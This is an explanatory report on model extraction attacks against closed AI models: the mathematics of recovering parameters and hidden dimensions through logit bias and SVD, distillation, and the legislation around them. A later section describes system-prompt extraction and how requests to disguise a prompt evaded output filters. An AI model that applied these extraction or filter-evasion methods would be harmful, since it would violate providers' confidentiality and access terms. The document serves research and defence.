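# Model extraction attacks on closed-source AI systems and the policy responses to them

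## What model extraction means and how closed models are queried

In a model extraction attack, someone queries an AI model and uses its answers to try to learn its private details or build another model with similar abilities. The targets are closed models, whose owners keep the inner workings private and let others use them only through an interface the owners control. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. Developers usually justify the secrecy by saying that models are expensive to train and are easier to attack when outsiders know more about them, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). But a company that sells access has to send out answers, and every answer reveals a little about the model.

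### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very long calculation that uses fixed numbers called weights, or parameters. A large model has billions of them. To set the weights during training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Anyone who has the finished weights and knows the architecture (the order of operations in which the weights are used) can run the model without the owner's help.

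Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's early LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 had about 100,000. The model then computes a single list of numbers, the hidden vector, from the tokens it has received so far. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, a measure of the model's width. It is far smaller than the vocabulary, ranging from 4,096 to 8,192 in those LLaMA models.

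The last layer turns the hidden vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. If $g(p)$ is the hidden vector for a prompt $p$, with length $h$, and the vocabulary has $l$ tokens, then the last layer is a table of weights $W$ with $l$ rows and $h$ columns, and the logits are

$$z = W \cdot g(p).$$

A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

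$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The natural logarithms of those probabilities, called log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the log-probabilities are the same as those between the logits, so someone who sees all the log-probabilities knows the logits except for a single constant added to all of them.

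Software picks one token according to the probabilities, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Many recent models produce a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the answer.

### What the user sees

Most people use a closed model through a chat window. Companies and researchers more often use an API, a programming interface that lets their own software send prompts and receive text in response, and they usually pay per token.

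Some APIs have returned more than that. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model whose API returned all the logits, but many APIs returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Many also let customers add a chosen number, called a "logit bias", to the logits of particular tokens before the softmax step, for example to ban or favour a word. OpenAI allowed this for up to 300 tokens at a time, with values from −100 to 100. Used together, the two features made it possible to reconstruct the full logits, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them.

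The owner keeps the weights, the hidden vector and the training data private, and often the architecture too. OpenAI did not disclose even GPT-4's size in its technical report on the model. Many American developers also hide their models' reasoning traces because a competitor could train on them, as the think tank CNAS explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

Owners also attach conditions to access. Google forbids distillation from Gemini without its permission, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Enforcing these conditions can be difficult, partly because the owner does not always run the interface. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud sends the request to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it.

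### Three things an attacker might want

Whether an extraction succeeds depends on what the attacker wants. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives, theft and reconnaissance. In theft, the attacker wants a copy to use or sell without paying for the original. In reconnaissance, the attacker wants to study a copy in order to attack the original later, for instance by finding inputs that fool it or working out whose data went into its training. The paper then sets out three goals, given here from hardest to easiest, with $O$ as the original model and $\hat{O}$ as the copy.

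- Functionally equivalent extraction requires $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$ for every possible input $x$.
- Fidelity extraction aims for a copy that agrees with the original as often as possible on inputs of some chosen kind. In their experiments, two models agree when they pick the same label.
- Task accuracy extraction aims for a copy that gives the right answer as often as possible, whether or not the original would have given it.

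Accuracy and fidelity can conflict. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates this with a drawing in which the original model is a straight line meant to separate crosses from dots, with four points on the wrong side. A slightly different line that leaves every plotted point on the same side as before has perfect fidelity, because it reproduces the four mistakes too. Another line that sorts all the points correctly is more accurate but less faithful. A thief would prefer the more accurate copy, while an attacker doing reconnaissance would prefer the more faithful one.

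An attacker cannot recover a model's exact weights from its answers alone, because different weights can produce the same answers. In a common type of neural network, doubling the weights leading into a neuron (one unit of a layer) and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the network's answers unchanged. So does reordering the neurons within a layer. At most, an attacker can use queries to identify a family of identically behaving networks that includes the original.

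Even functional equivalence is infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. The number of queries an attacker needs to find that fraction grows exponentially with the network's width. Training a copy on the original's answers does not produce an equivalent model either. To test this, they gave a hypothetical attacker every advantage and ran the owner's training procedure twice on the same data. Random starting values, the random order of the training examples and even small irregularities in the graphics chips' arithmetic were enough to produce two different models. Equivalence therefore requires calculating the weights directly, which they did for two-layer networks.

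These definitions come from work on classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of labels, but they apply fairly well to language models. An equivalent copy of a chatbot would have to assign the same probabilities to every token after every possible prompt. A copy that only needs task accuracy has to write working code, or solve mathematics problems, about as often as the original. It can use different words, and it could even be better than the original at some tasks. Task accuracy is the easiest goal to reach, and it is the useful one for a company that wants a competing product.

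### Recovering hidden features and reproducing abilities

For language models, a simpler division of extraction attacks into two types is more practical. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper about copying a model's ability to grade answers, separates "component extraction", which recovers internal parts such as weights, from "functionality extraction", which trains a substitute to behave like the target. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) makes much the same distinction. However, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also counts attempts to make a model repeat passages of its training data as model extraction.

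Recovering a model's hidden features gives an attacker facts about the model. When those features are weights, the attack is called parameter recovery, and the attacker calculates them from the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The recovered layers were accurate, but each was a small part of its model and could not run on its own. They were valuable because they revealed facts such as the hidden dimension, which can be used to roughly estimate a model's total size.

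Developers can reproduce a model's abilities in a working model of their own, usually by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the classic version, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for possible outputs. Customers of a closed model usually get only its text, so they train the student on that. The student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture, and its developer does not need to know any of the teacher's weights. However, the student may not closely resemble the teacher on kinds of questions that were not in its training.

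### Intrusion, jailbreaking and permitted distillation

Someone who breaks into the owner's servers and copies the weights gets the exact model, ready to run, which no amount of querying can provide. American developers have therefore spent heavily on cybersecurity and on guarding against disloyal employees. CNAS points out that distillation bypasses these defences because it needs no access to the weights. A few attacks fall between theft and querying, such as one in which researchers worked out a network's weights from the power consumption of the chip running it. Jagielski and colleagues list that experiment among extraction attacks, although it requires more than an API account.

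Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get a model to produce something its owner trained it to refuse. A jailbreak does not itself copy the model, but it can help with extraction, for example by exposing a hidden reasoning trace. In an April 2026 White House memorandum quoted by Asia Times, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign groups of "using jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information" as part of larger campaigns to copy American models.

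Permitted distillation is harder to separate from extraction, because the technique is the same. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The image-generation company Black Forest Labs has done so, and OpenAI and Google both offer distillation services to paying customers. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its openly published model Olmo 3. The difference is whether the model's owner consents, which the text of a prompt doesn't show. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a request for careful data analysis that looks harmless by itself. The company came to regard it as extraction only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

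### From prediction services to legislation

The mathematics of learning a function by querying its values predates commercial AI, but practical work on extraction grew quickly once companies began to sell predictions online. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked Amazon's and BigML's services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied one Amazon model with 650 queries, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary images and directly calculated the weights of small two-layer networks. Carlini and colleagues extended this work to commercial language models in 2024. By then the industry's concern was shifting to distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic and Google each published accounts of large-scale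 attempts to copy their models. On April 15, two Republican congressmen introduced the House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 a week later. The Kratsios memorandum came out the day after the vote. On August 5, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Senate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026).

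Over those ten years the usual meaning of "model extraction attack" changed. The attackers in the 2016 paper wanted a near-equivalent copy, and their best method was to solve for the parameters. In Washington the phrase now mostly means distillation without permission. The House bill's definition covers the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities in order to train or improve another model, although its full title refers to "extracting key technical features" and its opening statement mentions weights and architectures, which sounds like the older meaning. A researcher who worked out a closed model's hidden dimension and only published the number would not obviously fall under that definition. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from a think tank that supports the bill, treats "model extraction attack" as the bill's name for a distillation attack. The Senate bill uses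 "adversarial distillation" in its title and "model extraction attack" in its definitions for the same conduct.

Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack", while Google prefers "model extraction attack". Both companies chose the word "attack", and both have a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying the models they sell. In a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) refer to "malicious" distillation and acknowledge that distillation itself is legitimate.

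"Adversarial distillation" broadly means distilling a closed model against its owner's rules, usually on a large scale and through disguised accounts. CNAS uses the term more narrowly, for unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary or a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. The CNAS definition would exclude an American start-up that used false accounts to collect Claude's answers and trained its own model on them, even though the start-up would be using the same technique and breaking the same terms of service.

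## Solving for a model's parameters from its answers

Each answer from a model gives an equation whose unknowns are the model's weights. For the simplest kinds of model, someone who knows the general form can solve for every weight from a few answers. The equations for neural networks are much harder to solve, and researchers have solved for only the last layer of a commercial language model.

### Simple models

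Logistic regression is a common method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability with the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Suppose a company sells predictions from a model with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \sigma(2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5).$$

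An attacker who knows that the model is a logistic regression, but doesn't know its two weights and bias, can find them with three queries. The model returns about 0.622 for the input (0, 0), 0.924 for (1, 0) and 0.378 for (0, 1). The attacker inverts $\sigma$ by converting each probability $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which gives about 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. When both inputs are zero, only the bias is left, so the bias is 0.5. Changing the first input alone to 1 raises the total by 2, so the first weight is 2. Changing the second input alone to 1 lowers the total by 1, so the second weight is −1. The only error comes from rounding, and with probabilities given to three decimal places, the attacker would calculate a bias of 0.498.

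A model with $d$ inputs takes $d+1$ queries, however much data its owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions of this kind with 41 queries on average and never more than 113. The Amazon model they copied with 650 queries was a larger logistic regression that sorted images of handwritten digits into ten classes. Each class had 64 weights, one per input, and a bias, which made 650 unknowns in all. The attack took 70 seconds and cost 7 cents, as Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction at the time. Another Amazon model, built from census records, took 1,485 queries and 15 cents to copy. Amazon converted that model's inputs into a different form before using them, so the researchers first had to work out the conversion.

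The second company they tested, BigML, sold predictions from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, such as whether a loan is above a certain amount. A tree has no smooth formula to solve, but BigML also returned a confidence score, which usually differed from one end point of the tree to another. By changing one input at a time and watching for a new score, the researchers could locate each question in the tree. They recovered a credit-risk tree with 26 end points exactly, using 1,150 queries in about ten and a half minutes.

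Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. Its equations cannot be solved directly, so they used numerical optimisation to search for weights that fitted the answers. After 11,125 queries, their copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases. They found that if a service returned only its decision, without probabilities, an attacker could still find the weights of a two-class linear model by searching for inputs where the decision flips. This took about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as with probabilities.

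### Networks that switch on and off

Each neuron in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then applies an activation function to the total. ReLU, a popular activation function, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so a ReLU neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network behaves like a linear formula, and its output changes at a constant rate as the input changes.

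Suppose a network with one input and one neuron computes $f(x) = 3\max(0,\,2x - 1)$. Its output is zero until $x$ reaches 0.5, then rises with a slope of 6. Someone who can only query the network can find this kink and the change in slope, which is the product of the neuron's incoming weight (2) and outgoing weight (3). They can't determine the two weights separately, but any positive pair with the same product and the same kink gives the same function.

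*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended this idea to networks with several layers. The attack moves along a line of inputs until it finds a kink, a point where exactly one neuron switches on or off. It then measures how much the slope changes there in the direction of each input. No other neuron switches at that point, so the changes reveal the neuron's weights, up to a common scale. After doing this for every neuron in the first layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's output for any input and start on the second layer.

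Their largest network recognised handwritten digits and had 100,480 parameters. They extracted it in under an hour with about 3 million queries, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000004. A network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries, and the error was far smaller. A third network, with three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters, took about 230,000 queries.

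These results assume conditions that favor the attacker, who knows the network's architecture, can submit any list of numbers as input, and sees the raw output at full 64-bit precision. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov thought later work could relax most of these conditions, but that the network would still have to use ReLU or a similar function made of straight pieces, because otherwise there would be no kinks to find.

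A kink also doesn't show on which side of it the neuron is active. A layer of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible combinations of sides, and the 2020 attack had to guess among them in deeper networks. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), a later technique called the "neuron wiggle" finds the right combination in polynomial time, so the work grows as a power of the network's size instead of doubling with each extra neuron.

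Other researchers studied attacks in which the attacker sees only the final label, such as "dog" or "car", and not the raw output. Their first such attack, in 2024, took exponential time. At the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, another group presented a polynomial-time attack based on the shape of the boundaries between labels. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that the attack does not run in polynomial time in general. Some neurons are on for almost every input, and even one of them can halt the attack until the attacker finds an input that switches it off. Such inputs are rarer in deeper networks, and the search for them becomes exponentially harder with depth. The paper proposes cross-layer extraction as a workaround.

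In 2026 researchers extended the attacks to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. As of August, a label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling, a common type, remained an open problem. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) concerns convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker does not know. It also cites a paper from the August 2026 CRYPTO conference on networks with non-linear activations, which suggests that ReLU may not be as essential to the attacks as it seemed in 2020.

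### The distance to a full language model

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why these attacks did not work on commercial language models:

- The models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot nudge an input by a tiny amount to measure a slope.
- They use activation functions other than ReLU.
- They contain components that the attacks could not handle, such as attention, which combines information from different tokens.
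- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted so far.
- Their interfaces return numbers with limited precision.

Since then, researchers have made progress on some of these in the laboratory. Modern language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks, each with an attention part followed by a small feed-forward network. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights from chosen queries, in what it describes as a simplified setting without immediate implications. By December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong had recovered a complete block of about a million parameters (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*). Their method measures the combined effect of the attention part, uses that to recover the feed-forward network, separates the individual attention components, and then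 adjusts all the recovered parameters to fit the block's answers.

At the largest size, the attack needed only about a quarter to half a query per parameter, because each query returned 256 numbers. When the block ran in 64-bit arithmetic, the copy's output was almost identical to the original's. With the coarsest 16-bit format, the error was still below 1%. These results largely resolve the objections about attention and precision.

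However, the attacker in this experiment had access that no commercial API gives. Zheng and colleagues fed the block arbitrary lists of numbers in place of tokens and read the full list of numbers it produced. They knew the block's architecture, and the block had no mechanism for tracking word order. In a commercial model, dozens of blocks lie between the prompt and the answer, and the user sees only the result of the last one. Zheng and colleagues also describe a November 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues that handled several blocks at once. That attack used small artificial models, 128-bit arithmetic and access to all the internal vectors that came out of the final block.

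Size would be a problem even with such access. If a quarter of a query per parameter were enough at any scale, which nobody has shown, a model with 100 billion parameters would still take 25 billion queries. Errors would also build up, since an attacker who works block by block has to use the slightly wrong weights recovered from one block to solve for the next. No published attack comes close to recovering all the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

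### Finding a model's width from its last layer

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could skip a model's earlier layers and start with the last one. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same thing that year in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Both groups used the fact that a language model computes a very long list of logits from a much shorter hidden vector.

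Imagine a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of only two numbers. Its last layer $W$ has one row per token:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Three prompts lead to the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 1), which the attacker can't see. Multiplying each of them by $W$ gives the logits, which for now the attacker can see:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
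|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 |

The third column is 0.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. For the fourth token, for example, 0.6 × 0 − 0.2 × 5 = −1. Any other prompt's column would also be a combination of the first two, with different multipliers. Each column contains four numbers, but only two columns are independent because the hidden vector had only two numbers. The number of independent columns in a table is called its rank. An attacker can find the hidden dimension by adding prompts until the rank stops growing.

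With real models, rounding errors mean that no column is an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks a table into separate patterns and measures the strength of each. In the example, the strengths (singular values) are about 7.6, 3.2 and 0, so there are two real patterns. In a real model, the later values are tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an openly published model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

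"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" tested its method for estimating a model's width on six open models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. For five of them, the estimate was within one dimension of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768. That model barely uses eleven of its dimensions, so the method had measured the width that the model uses in practice.

The same logits nearly reveal $W$ itself. An attacker could take the first two columns of the table as the last layer, and assume that the hidden vectors for the three prompts were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.2). This invented model gives exactly the same logits as the real one. Its last layer is $W$ multiplied by the matrix

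$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose columns are the two hidden vectors that the attacker couldn't see. In general, singular value decomposition recovers $W \cdot G$ for some unknown invertible matrix $G$, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. To check their results on open models, Carlini and colleagues calculated the $G$ that best aligned the recovered layer with the real one. The remaining error was typically between 0.00003 and 0.0006 per weight, compared with about 0.02 for a layer of random weights.

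An attacker can narrow down $G$ further. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places it on a sphere, and $W$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid (a higher-dimensional ellipse). Fitting an ellipsoid to enough outputs leaves only a rotation unknown. Logits cannot reveal the rotation, because rotating the hidden vector and turning $W$ to compensate leaves the output unchanged. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) fitted the ellipsoid for a model with a hidden dimension of 64, mainly because they wanted to use it to identify which model had produced an output. They concluded that the method was infeasible for commercial models, since the computation grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, and going from 64 to 4,096 would multiply it by about 69 billion.

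Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the layer before the last, where the calculations stop being linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that the obstacle is more than a missing technique, because many different sets of weights in that layer would produce the same outputs. In a toy model, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the relevant part of the layer without affecting the outputs. That proportion comes from the toy model's design, in which all inputs lie within 8 of 64 possible dimensions, so seven-eighths of the weights have nothing to act on. An attacker who wanted a copy that worked on the same inputs would not need those weights. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues also suggests that an attacker who can freely choose a block's inputs can recover much more. An API customer's limited control over those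 inputs may therefore be as much of a practical barrier as the fact that different weights can produce the same outputs.

### Reconstructing the logits

The method needs logits for at least as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but these reflected any logit bias the user had set.

Both research groups exploited this combination. If a user adds a large bias $B$ to an unlikely token $i$, the token jumps into the top five and its log-probability becomes visible. The bias changes everyone's log-probability, because probabilities must still add up to 1, but it shifts all of them by the same amount. Comparing token $i$ with a reference token $R$, which has no bias, cancels the shift:

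$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B,$$

where $z$ stands for the original logits and $y$ for the log-probabilities in the answer.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the user adds a bias of 5 to the third. Its logit rises to 5, and its log-probability is then 3 higher than the first token's. Subtracting the bias gives −2, the original difference between the two logits. The user never learns the logits' absolute values, but the differences are enough to find the model's width.

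The reference token took up one of the five places, so each query gave four new values, and a full list of logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took 25,000 queries. An attacker who wanted only the hidden dimension could query just a few thousand tokens, as long as that number exceeded the hidden dimension. When Finlayson and colleagues repeated a query, OpenAI's API gave slightly different numbers, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They used the gap between the values of two unbiased tokens to tell which version had answered.

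### The commercial models measured in 2024

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested the method on five models that the company offered on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that every hidden dimension they found was correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
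| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the last layer of both ada and babbage, then deleted the data. They did not try this on the other three models, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. Finding those widths took tens of millions of queries, which were cheap only because each was very short.

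The attack could sometimes also identify which type of normalisation a model used. One type, LayerNorm, subtracts the average from the hidden vector before rescaling it, which removes one dimension. A small adjustment to the rank calculation can detect the missing dimension, and it did so in both ada and babbage.

Finlayson and colleagues had no agreement with OpenAI to withhold its figures, and published an estimate for another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. From nearly 6,000 outputs, they found that the singular values dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the measurement up. Most known models of that width had about 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably did too. This reasoning is weaker than the measurements in the table. Around 500 outputs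 would have to be corrupted to explain the gap, and a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, could have many more parameters in total.

Neither group thought the stolen information was dangerous in itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and Finlayson and colleagues wrote that a competitor could not use the hidden dimension to improve its own model. Finlayson's group even presented the leak as a feature, because customers could use it to check whether a provider had changed a model without telling them. The 2024 papers mattered more because they proved that outsiders could calculate exact facts about a commercial language model.

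### How the APIs changed

Until 2023, OpenAI's API let users see log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompt, which would have made the attack cheaper. After Carlini and colleagues reported their findings, OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. A user could still push an unlikely token to the top, but could no longer read its log-probability. Google also changed its API to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

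Separating the two features made the attack more expensive but still possible. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a user can raise the bias on another token until the model picks it instead. The bias needed is the difference between the two tokens' logits, and a user can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. By testing many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries per logit to 3.7, still more than the 0.25 needed before the features were separated. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a basic version of this method would raise the cost of mapping the model's possible outputs from about $500 to about $16,000.

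Once someone has made that map, collecting further outputs is much cheaper. In the four-token example, an attacker who knows the first two columns needs only two logits from a new prompt to work out the other two. For a real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, about 4,000 values are enough to work out the rest. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that one person could make the map and share it with others, and doubted that high prices alone would protect a model for long.

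Carlini and colleagues thought that removing the logit bias altogether would be effective, since they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but customers would lose a useful feature. They were less sure that removal would be enough, because they suspected that other settings, such as unlimited control over the randomness of the model's choices, could also reveal logits.

### What is still exposed

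The models in the 2024 experiments are now several generations old, and OpenAI had retired the three smaller ones by the time the results came out. The latest published accounts of what newer APIs reveal date from 2025. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (June 2025) describes OpenAI's API as still offering a logit bias, the option of always choosing the most likely token, and that token's log-probability. These were enough to find the values of other tokens slowly, by the halving method. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that users of two OpenAI APIs could find the log-probability of any token using the logit bias.

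Any scores that remain visible can contain more information than the provider intended. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that small classifiers trained on a model's top 20 logits could detect, with better than chance accuracy, details of the input that the user's question had not asked about. This reveals some of what the hidden vector contains, but it does not help to calculate any weights.

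APIs that hide all scores but still accept a logit bias are also vulnerable. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, exploited rounding to recover the absolute level of the logits, the one thing earlier attacks could not recover. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the gap between the numbers a computer can store doubles at every power of two, so values just above 32 are twice as far apart as values just below it. A user can choose biases that push two tokens' scores across a power of two, then infer from the winning token how the scores were rounded and what they were originally. Finding the exact logits of a pair of tokens took at most 52 queries.

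Chen and Gong tested this attack on public models running in three open-source programs, not on any closed service. They recovered the whole last layer of a small model, a matrix with 512 rows and 64 columns, up to the usual unknown transformation. The attack assumes that the service always picks the highest-scoring token and computes the same scores each time, but the scores from OpenAI's API varied when Finlayson and colleagues measured them in 2024. Providers can also block the attack with little computation by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. Even when the attack works, the absolute level of the logits is of little use for reproducing a model's answers, because softmax discards it.

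## Recovering hidden prompts, settings, training data and model identity

Much of a chatbot's behavior depends on factors other than its weights, and providers keep most of these secret too. They include the instructions the model receives before the user's message, the settings that control how software picks each token, and the choice of training text. Outsiders can learn some of this from ordinary answers, without the log-probabilities that parameter recovery needs.

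### System prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that software places before the user's first message, for example to give a chatbot a name, a tone and a list of forbidden topics. Many companies sell products that consist of another company's model plus a prompt, so a competitor who obtained the prompt could reproduce most of the product.

The simplest way to get a hidden prompt is to ask the model for it. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) tested 11 models with up to 105 differently worded requests to repeat their instructions. Because models sometimes invent a plausible prompt, the researchers also trained a small model to compare the answers. Answers that agree are less likely to be invented. With GPT-4, they recovered at least 90% of a prompt's tokens in 86% of cases, for less than $1 per prompt. Across the 11 models, the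 success rate ranged from 68% to 95%.

The researchers also tried the attack on commercial products, where the true prompt is usually unknown. Claude 3 was an exception because a version of its prompt was public. The recovered text lacked three sentences from the public version and had one extra, but several separate attempts gave consistent results, so Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the meantime.

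Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the hidden prompt. It stopped the basic attack completely on the three models for which they reported this result. When they asked models to disguise the prompt's text, the filter still stopped nearly every attempt on the small Alpaca-7B, but they recovered 68% to 80% of prompts from the much larger Llama-2-chat-70B, which followed the instruction better.

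In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of prompt extraction and reported success on all 41 models they tried in January 2026, 12 of them closed. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced similar descriptions. Only xAI's Grok returned its prompt word for word. They got a detailed paraphrase from 29% of the models, and from most of the rest only basic facts and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. They reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and a model accessed that way may have no long product prompt to reveal.

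A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence, because the researchers knew the prompts. They gave the prompts to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, and scored how closely the recovered text matched the original in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.72. Telling the models not to reveal the prompt lowered it to 0.68, and describing the known attacks to them lowered it to 0.59. The scores measure similarity in meaning, not the share of the prompt that leaked, so two texts on the same subject can score well above zero even if their details differ.

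*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that existing prompt-extraction attacks worked less well when prompts were longer and more structured, as commercial prompts often are, and when a service hid part of the model's output.

### Working backwards from probabilities

A second method needs a model's next-token log-probabilities, each of which depends slightly on all the text before it. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and could still detect the change in the probabilities much further on. They then used 2.3 million prompts to train a second model to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities. It recovered 27% of prompts to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, word for word.

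Many of the failed reconstructions were close to the original prompt. For example, the method reconstructed a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* as one about whether J.D. Salinger won the Pulitzer Prize for *The Catcher in the Rye*. The method handled prompts of up to 64 tokens, and it worked poorly unless it had almost the entire list of probabilities.

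*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* improved on this by using the probabilities for many successive tokens of the answer instead of just the first. Exact recovery rose from 23% to 51% for the chat version of Llama 2. It was lower for the newer Llama 3, at 33%, perhaps because that model had more thorough safety training. The method also needs only a few thousand log-probabilities per token instead of the full list.

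Neither paper recovered a prompt from a closed model, and access has since become more restricted. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that, by July 2026, most commercial providers returned a log-probability only for the token the model generated and no longer offered a logit bias. For current closed models, asking for the prompt in plain text is the more practical attack.

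### Sampling settings

Three common settings control how software picks a token once the model has computed its logits. The software divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax step, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold $p$. API customers can often choose these settings, but a company that builds a product on the API may want to hide its choices from competitors, because testing different settings with human readers is expensive.

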